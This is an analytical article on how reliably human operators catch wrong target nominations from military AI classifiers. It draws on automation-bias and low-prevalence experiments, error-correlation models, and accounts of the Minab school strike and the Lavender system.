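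In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an overlap of 36%, and the classifier is 1.9 times as capable as the operators. The limit for a fully trusting person is then 2.05, so the team would narrowly beat the classifier. The comparison is rough because, in the model, the person sees the full strength of the AI's evidence and can overrule it in both directions, and both kinds of mistake count equally.

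Kong and colleagues tested the model on question answering rather than targeting. In their data, online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older chatbots, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with a chatbot. GPT-4o alone scored 88%, compared with 85% for the people using it. Llama and its users scored about the same. The workers gave the AI only about 0.29 of the weight they should have.

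The data provide little evidence about double-counting, because the overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. With trust as low as 0.29, the model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds 86%. The harmful effect of a stronger AI is therefore a mathematical result, and these workers' overlap with the AI was far too low to test it. Overlap may well be higher when the operator and classifier use the same image. It reached about 20% in mathematics, where people and chatbots drew on much the same knowledge.

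### Limits on what a team can gain

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a critical correlation between a person's errors and a machine's, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two alone. Their reason is that in most of the disagreements that remain, neither side has good evidence. The result does not cover cases where the person and machine work out a new answer together.

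Their correlation describes the errors themselves, not the evidence behind them, and the two numbers can differ widely. For civilian objects in the running example, it enters the joint rate like this:

joint false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.20 + r × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.80)

At a joint rate of 2.9%, the error correlation r is 0.22. Many people would call that weak, but it corresponds to an evidence correlation of 0.5, which nearly triples the wrong approvals. Even if operators approved all 45 wrong nominations, r would be only 0.46, because operators make many more errors than the classifier and most of those errors must fall on other objects.

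Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the critical value is not useful for a weapon like this one. Under this formula, two equally accurate judges can help each other if their error correlation is below their accuracy, but this holds only when both are close to guessing. At 80% accuracy, the fuller formula from which they derive it gives a limit of 3.2, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

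Their data on photographs are more informative. One set, ImageNet-16H, has 1,200 images in 16 categories, judged by 145 people and 20 AI models. Guo and colleagues formed 4,000 pairs of one person and one model and calculated how well each pair would do with the best combining rule. In 2,153 pairs, the error correlation was below the critical value, and the pair beat its better member by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other 1,847, the person and model made too many of the same errors for combining their answers to help much, and the average gain of 0.3 points could be chance. The observed critical value was about 0.20 with 16 categories and 0.74 with two, so neither figure should be applied to a new task. The photographs were also not drone or satellite images, and a formula combined the answers, whereas an operator has to combine them by eye, often in a hurry.

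Adding more operators does not necessarily solve the problem, because the machine's label can lead them all to make the same error. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people in virtual-reality headsets pick out targets from a simulated drone in poor visibility. A marker around each object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50% of the time if it had answered instantly and 61% if it had answered after a delay. When Baker and colleagues combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of eight, the teams reached 74% with the instant AI and 100% with the delayed one.

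They attribute the difference to more strongly correlated errors under the instant AI. That is plausible, but the delayed AI was also more accurate, which could have changed how people treated it. The lower individual accuracy could also explain part of the gap, because a vote among people who are right half the time stays near 50% even if their errors are independent.

### The Minab school strike

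On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children, and identified all 157 by name. An Iranian prosecutor put the toll at 156. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, of the countries in the war, only the United States is known to have. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons, not stray ones, hit the school, so the mistake was in the military's choice of target.

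The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite pictures reviewed by NPR show that the two were walled off from each other at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found a school website, an entry in a local business listing, and playground markings in images from the months before the strike. Anyone who looked at these sources could have learned that the building was a school.

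The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump has blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region as head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with a US strike.

Explanations of how it happened come from leaks about an inquiry that the Pentagon had still not published in October. In March, The New York Times reported preliminary findings that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the war and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose targets, so the note never reached commanders. This account comes from Шафирко (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом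 по школе в Иране*, a summary on the Russian state news site Vesti, which has reasons to publicise an American failure.

A longer Bloomberg investigation followed in September. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline goes further than the officials did, because it names only AI and they listed four causes.

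Publication of the findings has been delayed repeatedly. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), again citing Bloomberg, said the nearly finished report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest.

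The role of AI remains in dispute. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that the compound was probably on a target list analysts had built over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. They said people missed the changes, and that software that compared satellite images might have found them. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not create targets directly but works with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, but that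 the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Software can pass on an outdated entry exactly as designed, and people can still rely too much on the software. No public evidence shows that a classifier picked out the school from an image, so we can't infer anything about Maven's recognition errors from Minab. But Minab does show how shared data can weaken a series of checks. Albergotti's sources describe military lawyers who scrutinise the target list and reviewers who look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Four independent reviewers who each caught 80% of wrong targets would together miss one in 625, but if all four consult the same wrong entry, they may all miss the error every time.

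The order of the checks can create dependence too. Albergotti reports that a reviewer who notices an anomaly commonly sends the target for an automated comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether this happened for Minab. A comparison that starts only after a reviewer becomes suspicious cannot catch errors that no reviewer suspected.

The Trump administration had already removed one source of separate information in 2025, when it ended a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). It is unknown whether the programme would have flagged this school.

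Since the strike, Palantir has worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office to alter the targeting software in dozens of ways, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether civilians use a building. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself, and some defence officials remain worried about outdated intelligence.

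The added public information is probably the most useful of these changes, because a business listing does not inherit the errors of a military database. Rechecking an entry helps only if the check uses another source. Central Command has published no figures on how many wrong targets the new procedure finds.

### Measuring the dependence

Two separate error rates cannot reveal whether the errors fall on the same objects. For that, assessors need to record both answers for each object whose true identity they know. If the evidence in the running example has a correlation of 0.5, the results for the 900 civilian objects would look like this:

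| | Operator calls it a target | Operator calls it civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier nominates it | 26 | 19 | 45 |
| Classifier does not nominate it | 154 | 701 | 855 |
| Total | 180 | 720 | 900 |

If the errors were independent, the first row would be 9 and 36. To fill in the second row, operators must also judge objects that the classifier did not nominate, which they never see in normal use. Assessors need a similar table for military objects, kept separate because combining the two would again include the harmless agreement on real tanks. Separate tables for clear and blurred images, or for different kinds of civilian vehicle, can show where the shared errors come from.

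Operators should give these answers before they see the nomination. Otherwise the table mixes errors from shared evidence with errors the label caused. The workers in Kong and colleagues' data recorded an answer and their confidence, then saw the AI's response and answered again. Suppose a trial finds that operators approve 26 of the 45 wrong nominations. If they had mistaken the same 26 for targets without the label, a different sensor or a new source of information is likely to help most. If they had mistaken only 9 of the 26, the label accounts for the other 17, and the remedy is to change how the interface presents nominations or how operators use them.

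Answering before they see the nomination may also make operators more careful than they would be in service, where it appears immediately. The trial's final answers could therefore overstate the catch rate, so assessors also need a group of operators who see the nomination from the start.

Trial organisers need to establish what each object is from a separate source, such as a recent visit to the site. If they take its "true" identity from the same database that the classifier and the operators use, they will score the approval of a building like the Minab school as correct.

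## How often operators accept wrong nominations

The running example assumes a catch rate of 80%. Experiments on how people respond to wrong advice from a machine help indicate whether that figure is realistic.

### Errors of commission and omission

People who rely too much on a machine can make errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because it did not alert them. Kahn and colleagues give examples of both in their 2024 study of automation bias. The British Post Office believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, and wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had been watching a film.

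Operators who confirm nominations are mainly exposed to errors of commission, because they see only what the machine nominates. If the machine leaves out a military object, the operator misses it, but this does not cause an attack on a civilian object. Omissions within a nominated scene are more dangerous. A bright box around a truck may keep an operator from noticing a family beside it that the software did not mark.

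The evidence is mixed on whether highlighting a target makes operators miss other important things. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reviews radiology research in which software that marked suspicious areas on scans drew readers' attention away from other important information, or led them to stop searching too soon. In the paper's own experiment, 41 US soldiers in virtual-reality headsets decided whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Highlighting the approaching soldier made little difference to how well they noticed the civilian.

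### The West Point experiment

The most direct military evidence on errors of commission comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?* They tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 respondents to a 2022 survey in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden. After each first answer, most participants saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then keep or change their answer.

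Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The 516 trials appear to include all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, whether right or wrong. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions provided AI advice, which would give about 524 such trials. Only about half of them would have contained wrong advice, so the 3.9% figure does not imply that cadets caught 96% of the AI's errors.

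A second analysis used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. The estimated rate of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%). These figures still do not directly measure the catch rate. The study defined following advice as switching to it, so participants whose first answer already matched the wrong advice were apparently counted as rejecting the advice if they kept that answer.

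The practice rounds allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the public 52%, barely better than chance. The last two rows of the table show the result, assuming that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as those in practice and that nobody whose first answer matched wrong advice then changed it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
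| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gave up a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it (estimate) | 11% | 35% |
| Ended with the correct answer despite wrong advice (estimate) | 69% | 34% |

The last row is the closest to a catch rate, although it covers both enemy aircraft that the AI labelled friendly and friendly aircraft that it labelled enemy. Most of the cadets' failures come from aircraft they had misjudged before the AI gave advice. The true figures may be lower, because the practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit.

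The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the analysed trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. But the scoring inflates these numbers too. If half of the 516 cadet trials contained correct advice, cadets were scored as rejecting it in 229 of about 258. Since they were right on 77% of the practice aircraft, in most of those 229 trials they probably agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The 44–45% should therefore not be used as a wrongful rejection rate.

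Participants in this study would also have lost nothing, on average, by ignoring the AI's advice. The researchers assigned correct and incorrect recommendations at random, so the AI was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers.

In the study by Kahn and colleagues, some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and others that it was still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public responded almost equally to both. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. A tested system probably does deserve more trust, but in this study the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. If a military tells operators that a classifier has passed its tests, they may accept more of its wrong nominations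 as well as more of its right ones. Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%), so they may have been responding to advice in general rather than to machines.

Military education may explain the gap between the groups, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years in which AI tools became far more common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The second argument is weaker for people under 26 than for the population as a whole. However, familiarity with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the three years may matter less than one would expect. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft and more sceptical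 of AI. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

Both groups probably caught more errors because they answered before seeing the advice. To accept wrong advice, a participant whose first answer was correct had to change it, with a reminder of that answer on the screen. In Baker and colleagues' drone experiment, people were right 11 percentage points less often when a wrong AI answered immediately than when it answered after a delay. If an immediate label had the same effect on the cadets, their estimated catch rate would fall from 69% to 58%.

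### Soldiers and drone operators with identification aids

Other military experiments provide less evidence about the catch rate but more about what affects it. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people by day and night. The system highlighted people without labelling them as friend or enemy, but it was more likely to highlight enemies in some conditions and friends in others, so a highlight in those conditions was a hint about identity.

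The aid helped soldiers find people, especially at night, and soldiers distinguished friends from enemies better among highlighted people than among the rest. Their threshold for calling a highlighted person an enemy also shifted with the system's bias, but by less than would have maximised accuracy. Students judging coloured dots in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments also adjusted only partially. Operators of a weapon may therefore start to treat a nomination as evidence that a person is an enemy, even if the interface never displays the word "enemy".

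A stronger hint can remove soldiers' usual caution. For *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. Each target wore a friendly or enemy camouflage pattern, or a mixture of the two. In one condition, the soldiers saw only a box around the target. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the AI's estimate of how likely the target was to be an enemy.

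The estimate made little difference for nearby targets with a clear pattern. For distant ones, soldiers who called the target an enemy were wrong 18% of the time with only the box and 33% with the dots. These percentages are the same kind of measure as the wrong share of approved targets in the running example. The 95% intervals overlap (6–34% and 20–47%), so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, the soldiers seem to have relied on the AI most when the target was hardest to see, and the simulated AI was least accurate at a distance. Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate, which suggests that soldiers needed less evidence to call a target an enemy but got no better or worse at telling the two patterns apart.

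An aid's reliability also matters. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports a live-fire test in which 12 military police officers shot at pop-up targets, five friendly and ten enemy in each scenario. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable, and they wore goggles with different amounts of tint. The aid's reliability and the tint both affected how many friendly targets they shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed, so a test that counted only enemy targets hit would not have detected the harm from an unreliable aid.

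Telling people how reliable the aid is may help. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research, including experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. They simulated a device that sends a laser signal from a rifle to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken. The researchers calculated the best threshold for each level of reliability and compared it with the threshold participants actually used, which showed whether they relied on the device too much or too little.

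Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability on their own, but relied on it appropriately once the researchers told them the true figure. But a military can only give operators the right figure if it knows how well the classifier performs in local conditions. Soldiers who learned that Maven recognised 60% of tanks would still have trusted it too much in snow, where it recognised 30%.

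People's expectations also affect whom they identify as enemies. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village without an identification aid. They reported more enemies when their instructions mentioned a general threat. They did not identify significantly more of the real enemies, but they mistook slightly more friends and neutral people for enemies, an effect that was only marginally significant. If that effect is real, a tense briefing before a shift could lower the catch rate without any change in the software.

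In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) used a task closer to that of an operator confirming nominations. They put 22 Army drone operators, who averaged about six years' experience, in a flight simulator for an hour. The operators' main task was to search a crowded area for an important person. Meanwhile, software reported the locations of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared. The reports were false 10% of the time for half the operators and 30% of the time for the others.

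Two standard questionnaires found no difference in trust between the groups. On a single question, operators with the better software were more willing to trust it over their own judgment when unsure. The gap in trust was largest among the most tired operators, but each group had only 11 people, too few for firm conclusions about subgroups. Wilson and colleagues recorded how operators used the software but did not report what share of its mistakes they caught. Their results nevertheless suggest that asking operators how much they trust a classifier is a poor substitute for counting the mistakes they catch, because even a threefold difference in false reports hardly changed the questionnaire results.

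### When many markers are wrong

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) found, in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, that people who saw many false markers became less suspicious and checked less carefully. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. For some participants, the aid put tank icons above houses as well as tanks, and for the others it left some tanks unmarked. The share of correct markings ranged from 25% to 100%.

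Participants whose aid showed false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank, as those whose aid left tanks unmarked. As false icons became more common, participants spent less time on each picture, although there was no time limit. When icons were missing, participants searched for longer and made up for the aid's mistakes. The two groups gave similar trust ratings, so participants may not have noticed how much the false icons harmed their performance.

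Monfort and colleagues suspect the clutter led people to give up. An online worker earning $3 has less reason to persist than a soldier who might kill someone by mistake. Still, people clicked on houses, even though a house is much easier to tell from a tank than a tractor is. A third of the nominations from the running example's classifier are wrong, which is within the range they tested, so its operators might also become less careful if developers lowered its threshold.

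This does not mean that rare machine errors are safe, because people may stop expecting them.

### Time pressure

None of these experiments varied only the time limit. The West Point study allowed 10 or 7 seconds but did not report results separately for each limit.

The two virtual-reality experiments with US soldiers allow an informal comparison. In the 2022 experiment, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average to classify a target. For the 2024 experiment, the researchers added points for good performance and a small chance that an enemy soldier would shoot first and end the trial early. The average time fell to 3.3 seconds. Error rates rose from 6.6% to about 27% on the clearest camouflage patterns, and from 12% to 30% on moderately mixed patterns. Soldiers were guessing on almost evenly mixed patterns in both experiments.

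Hurry is a likely cause, but not the only possible one. Different soldiers took part, and the researchers had made the task of watching the windows harder. They had also moved the distant starting point closer, which should have made the targets easier to identify.

If hurry caused the whole increase on clear patterns, its effect would be equivalent to a fall in d′ from about 3.0 to 1.2. Suppose hurry lowered the d′ of the operators in the running example by the same proportion, from 2.12 to 0.86. If they still rejected only 10% of the correct nominations, their catch rate would fall from 80% to 34%, and they would approve 30 civilian objects instead of 9. To keep the catch rate at 80%, they would have to reject about half of the correct nominations.

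Soldiers in the 2024 experiment called only 34% of the clearly patterned targets enemies, so they more often let an enemy pass than shot a friend. Gardony and colleagues suggest that this caution may come from military training. Official instructions can also have the opposite effect. A 1991 US Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote in their 2024 study, told crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct identification signal from it.

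### The reporting on Lavender

The most disputed claims about hurried approval in a real war concern the Israeli system Lavender. *+972 Magazine*'s sources said that operators spent about 20 seconds on each target and that the system's error rate was about 10%. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. Their remark is brief, appears in a footnote, and does not settle the matter.

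The two explanations lead to different estimates of the error rate. If operators approved every nomination, the 10% applies to approved targets as well. If commanders changed the confidence level they required, the share of wrong nominations also changed, so a 10% figure from one period may not apply to another. Neither account includes how many wrong nominations operators rejected, which would be the most helpful number.

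The length of a check is not enough to estimate how often operators accept wrong nominations. Soldiers in the 2024 experiment needed only 3.3 seconds to compare uniforms, and were often right. An image usually doesn't show whether a man belongs to Hamas, so an operator who has 20 seconds but no other information about him may do no better than one who has two.

### When people disbelieve a correct machine

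Relying too little on a machine can also kill people. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before.

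The two studies led by Kahn describe the crew's mistake differently. The 2026 paper says the crew rejected the system's output and substituted its own judgment, which would be algorithm aversion. The 2024 paper says the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, the crew failed to perceive it correctly under stress, and trusting Aegis more would have helped only if somebody had read the display correctly. The Navy trained its crews to put human decisions first and to expect faults in the equipment, whereas the Army encouraged its Patriot missile crews to trust their system, which contributed to the opposite mistake in 2003.

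The *Vincennes* crew could attack an aircraft that the machine had not identified as a threat. If a weapon attacks only what a classifier nominates and an operator approves, an object correctly classified as civilian never reaches the operator. Under-reliance then leads operators to reject military targets, such as the 9 in the running example, but not to attack civilians. However, armed forces also attack targets that people find themselves. A campaign's total error rate has to include those attacks, so it can be high even if the error rate for machine nominations is low.

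Under-reliance is also common in less dramatic settings. Wilson and colleagues mention Army operators of the Shadow drone who land it by hand instead of using its highly reliable automatic landing, even though manual landing takes a long checklist and increases the risk of human error. The online workers in Kong and colleagues' data gave a chatbot less than a third of the weight it deserved. Training that only warns operators against trusting the machine may therefore raise the catch rate but also lead them to reject many correct targets.

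### Which catch rates the evidence supports

Only a few experiments provide a number that resembles a catch rate.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of the machine's wrong answers that people did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots, with an aid that was right 93% of the time | 113 adults | about 70% |
| Aircraft identification, with a first answer before the advice | 236 cadets | about 69% (estimate) |
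| Simulated drone search, AI answer after a delay | 17 adults | 61% |
| Simulated drone search, immediate AI answer | 17 adults | 50% |
| Aircraft identification, with a first answer before the advice | 702 members of the public | about 34% (estimate) |

The results support a catch rate of roughly 50–70% for attentive people who can do the task reasonably well. In the running example, operators in this range would approve 14–23 civilian objects instead of 9, and 14–22% of approved targets would be wrong. The catch rate may be as low as the public's 34% when people can barely do the task without help.

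Real operators could do better than this range. They might set a stricter threshold to avoid killing civilians, which most of these experiments gave participants no reason to do. Some operators also have maps, intercepted messages or a second camera, which no participant had. But operators could also do worse, because they see the label first, rarely learn whether they were right, and may rely on the same blurred image or outdated database as the classifier.

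The assumed 80% is therefore possible but optimistic. Without measurements from the weapon's own operators, an assessor should also calculate the result for a catch rate of 50%. Even 50% is too high if operators approve nominations without looking, or if nothing they can see distinguishes farm workers from fighters.

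## Why rare machine errors are harder to catch

A catch rate measured with one classifier may not hold for a better one. People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Operators who confirm nominations are looking for errors, and a better classifier makes fewer of them. In the running example, a third of the nominations are wrong. If developers cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% and the classifier still finds 90 military objects, only about 5% of its nominations (4.5 of 94.5) are wrong.

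### Experiments on rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the founding experiment in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures made to resemble X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, quote these figures and report a similar experiment. Ten young adults missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% of the pictures did, and 31% when 2% did. They almost never reported a tool that was not there.

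Confirmation reverses this task, because most of what the operator sees is a target. Wolfe and Van Wert tested a closer match in 2010, using simulated luggage that contained a target 98% of the time. Participants reported more targets in bags that had none, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). An operator who made the same error would approve a wrong nomination.

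In the best test on professionals, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 scans in one sitting, with cancer in half the scans, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

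Besides prevalence, the two readings differed in setting, because one was clinical work and the other was obviously an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated with real patients, which would make the measured effect of prevalence smaller. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the miss and false-positive rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists may therefore have been worse at telling scans with cancer from scans without it in the clinic, in addition to applying a stricter threshold for reporting cancer there.

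Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who read cervical smears. A much larger dataset comes from a phone game, Airport Scanner, which Mitroff and Biggs (2013) used in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not trained screeners, and some rare items may have been harder to recognise. But the result is a reason to look at particular kinds of error, because even if 5% of all nominations are wrong, an operator may see a wrongly nominated ambulance only once in several thousand nominations.

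### Diminishing returns from a better classifier

For the table, suppose that operators catch 80% of the wrong nominations with the old classifier but only 50% with the new one, and that they reject 10% of the correct nominations with either classifier.

| Classifier's false-alarm rate | Wrong nominations | Catch rate | Wrong approvals | Wrong approvals per civilian object seen | Wrong share of approved targets |
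|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 80% | 9 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 50% (assumed) | 2.25 | 0.25% | 2.7% |

The classifier makes a tenth as many errors, but wrong approvals fall only to a quarter, from 9 to 2.25. An assessor who reused the old catch rate would predict 0.9 wrong approvals, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

The new classifier is still worth having, because even if operators stopped none of its wrong nominations, wrong approvals would fall from 9 to 4.5. If developers only halved the false-alarm rate, there would be 22.5 wrong nominations, and a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would bring wrong approvals back to 9.

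The laboratory results suggest that a catch rate of 50% is somewhat pessimistic for the running example. If the whole rise in the radiologists' misses came from a change of threshold, the same change would lower the example's catch rate from 80% to 58%. The change in the 2005 experiment would lower it to 46%. But both studies compared a prevalence of 50% with one of about 1%, while the share of wrong nominations in the example falls only from 33% to 5%, and a smaller change in prevalence probably has a smaller effect.

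### When a lower threshold makes sense

Most of the effect comes from the decision threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one. On average, their threshold was 1.80 between-person standard deviations higher, while sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could be chance. Threshold shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They still expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

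For an operator, the corresponding shift is to require less evidence before approving. This can be rational, because the best threshold falls with β, the odds that a nomination is wrong multiplied by the relative cost of a wrong approval. Measured in standard deviations above the average civilian object, it lies at

best threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ d′

The operators' d′ is 2.12. The odds that a nomination is wrong are 45 to 90, or 0.5, with the old classifier and 4.5 to 90, or 0.05, with the new one. If confirming a wrong nomination is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold for confirming falls from 0.74 to −0.35.

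With the new classifier, lowering the threshold from the present 0.84 to −0.35 would reduce operators' total mistakes but triple the number of civilian objects they approve for attack. At 0.84, they would make 0.9 wrong approvals and 9 wrongful rejections, about 10 mistakes in all. At −0.35, they would make 2.9 wrong approvals and 0.6 wrongful rejections, a total of 3.5. If a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the lower threshold raises the weighted total from 18 to 29.

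The table shows the best catch rate for different costs, with the wrongful rejection rate in brackets.

| Cost of a wrong approval relative to a wrongful rejection | Old classifier (a third of nominations wrong) | New classifier (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% (8%) | 36% (1%) |
| 10 | 97% (38%) | 77% (8%) |
| 100 | over 99% (78%) | 97% (38%) |

A tenfold drop in the odds that a nomination is wrong has the same effect on the best threshold as a tenfold drop in the weight given to killing civilians by mistake. Even operators who give civilian deaths a heavy weight should therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the classifier improves, because each extra error they catch means rejecting more real targets. A commander who wants the catch rate to stay the same has to accept losing more real targets, and should tell operators so. Harm results when operators adjust to how rarely the machine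 is wrong without considering the consequences of each error.

### Stopping too early, and pressing the usual button

Another possible cause, besides a shifted threshold, is that some searchers never look at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-movement studies, reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. Wolfe's group describes this as a second threshold, for how long to search before giving up. A nomination points the operator to one object, so there is less to search. But the operator still has to look for reasons to reject it, such as a farm trailer behind the vehicle or a family beside it, and may stop after a glance.

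Haste alone does not explain the effect. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe's group gave participants "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but misses remained fairly high. In the experiment where 98% of bags contained targets, false alarms rose even though the frequent "yes" answers were not unusually fast.

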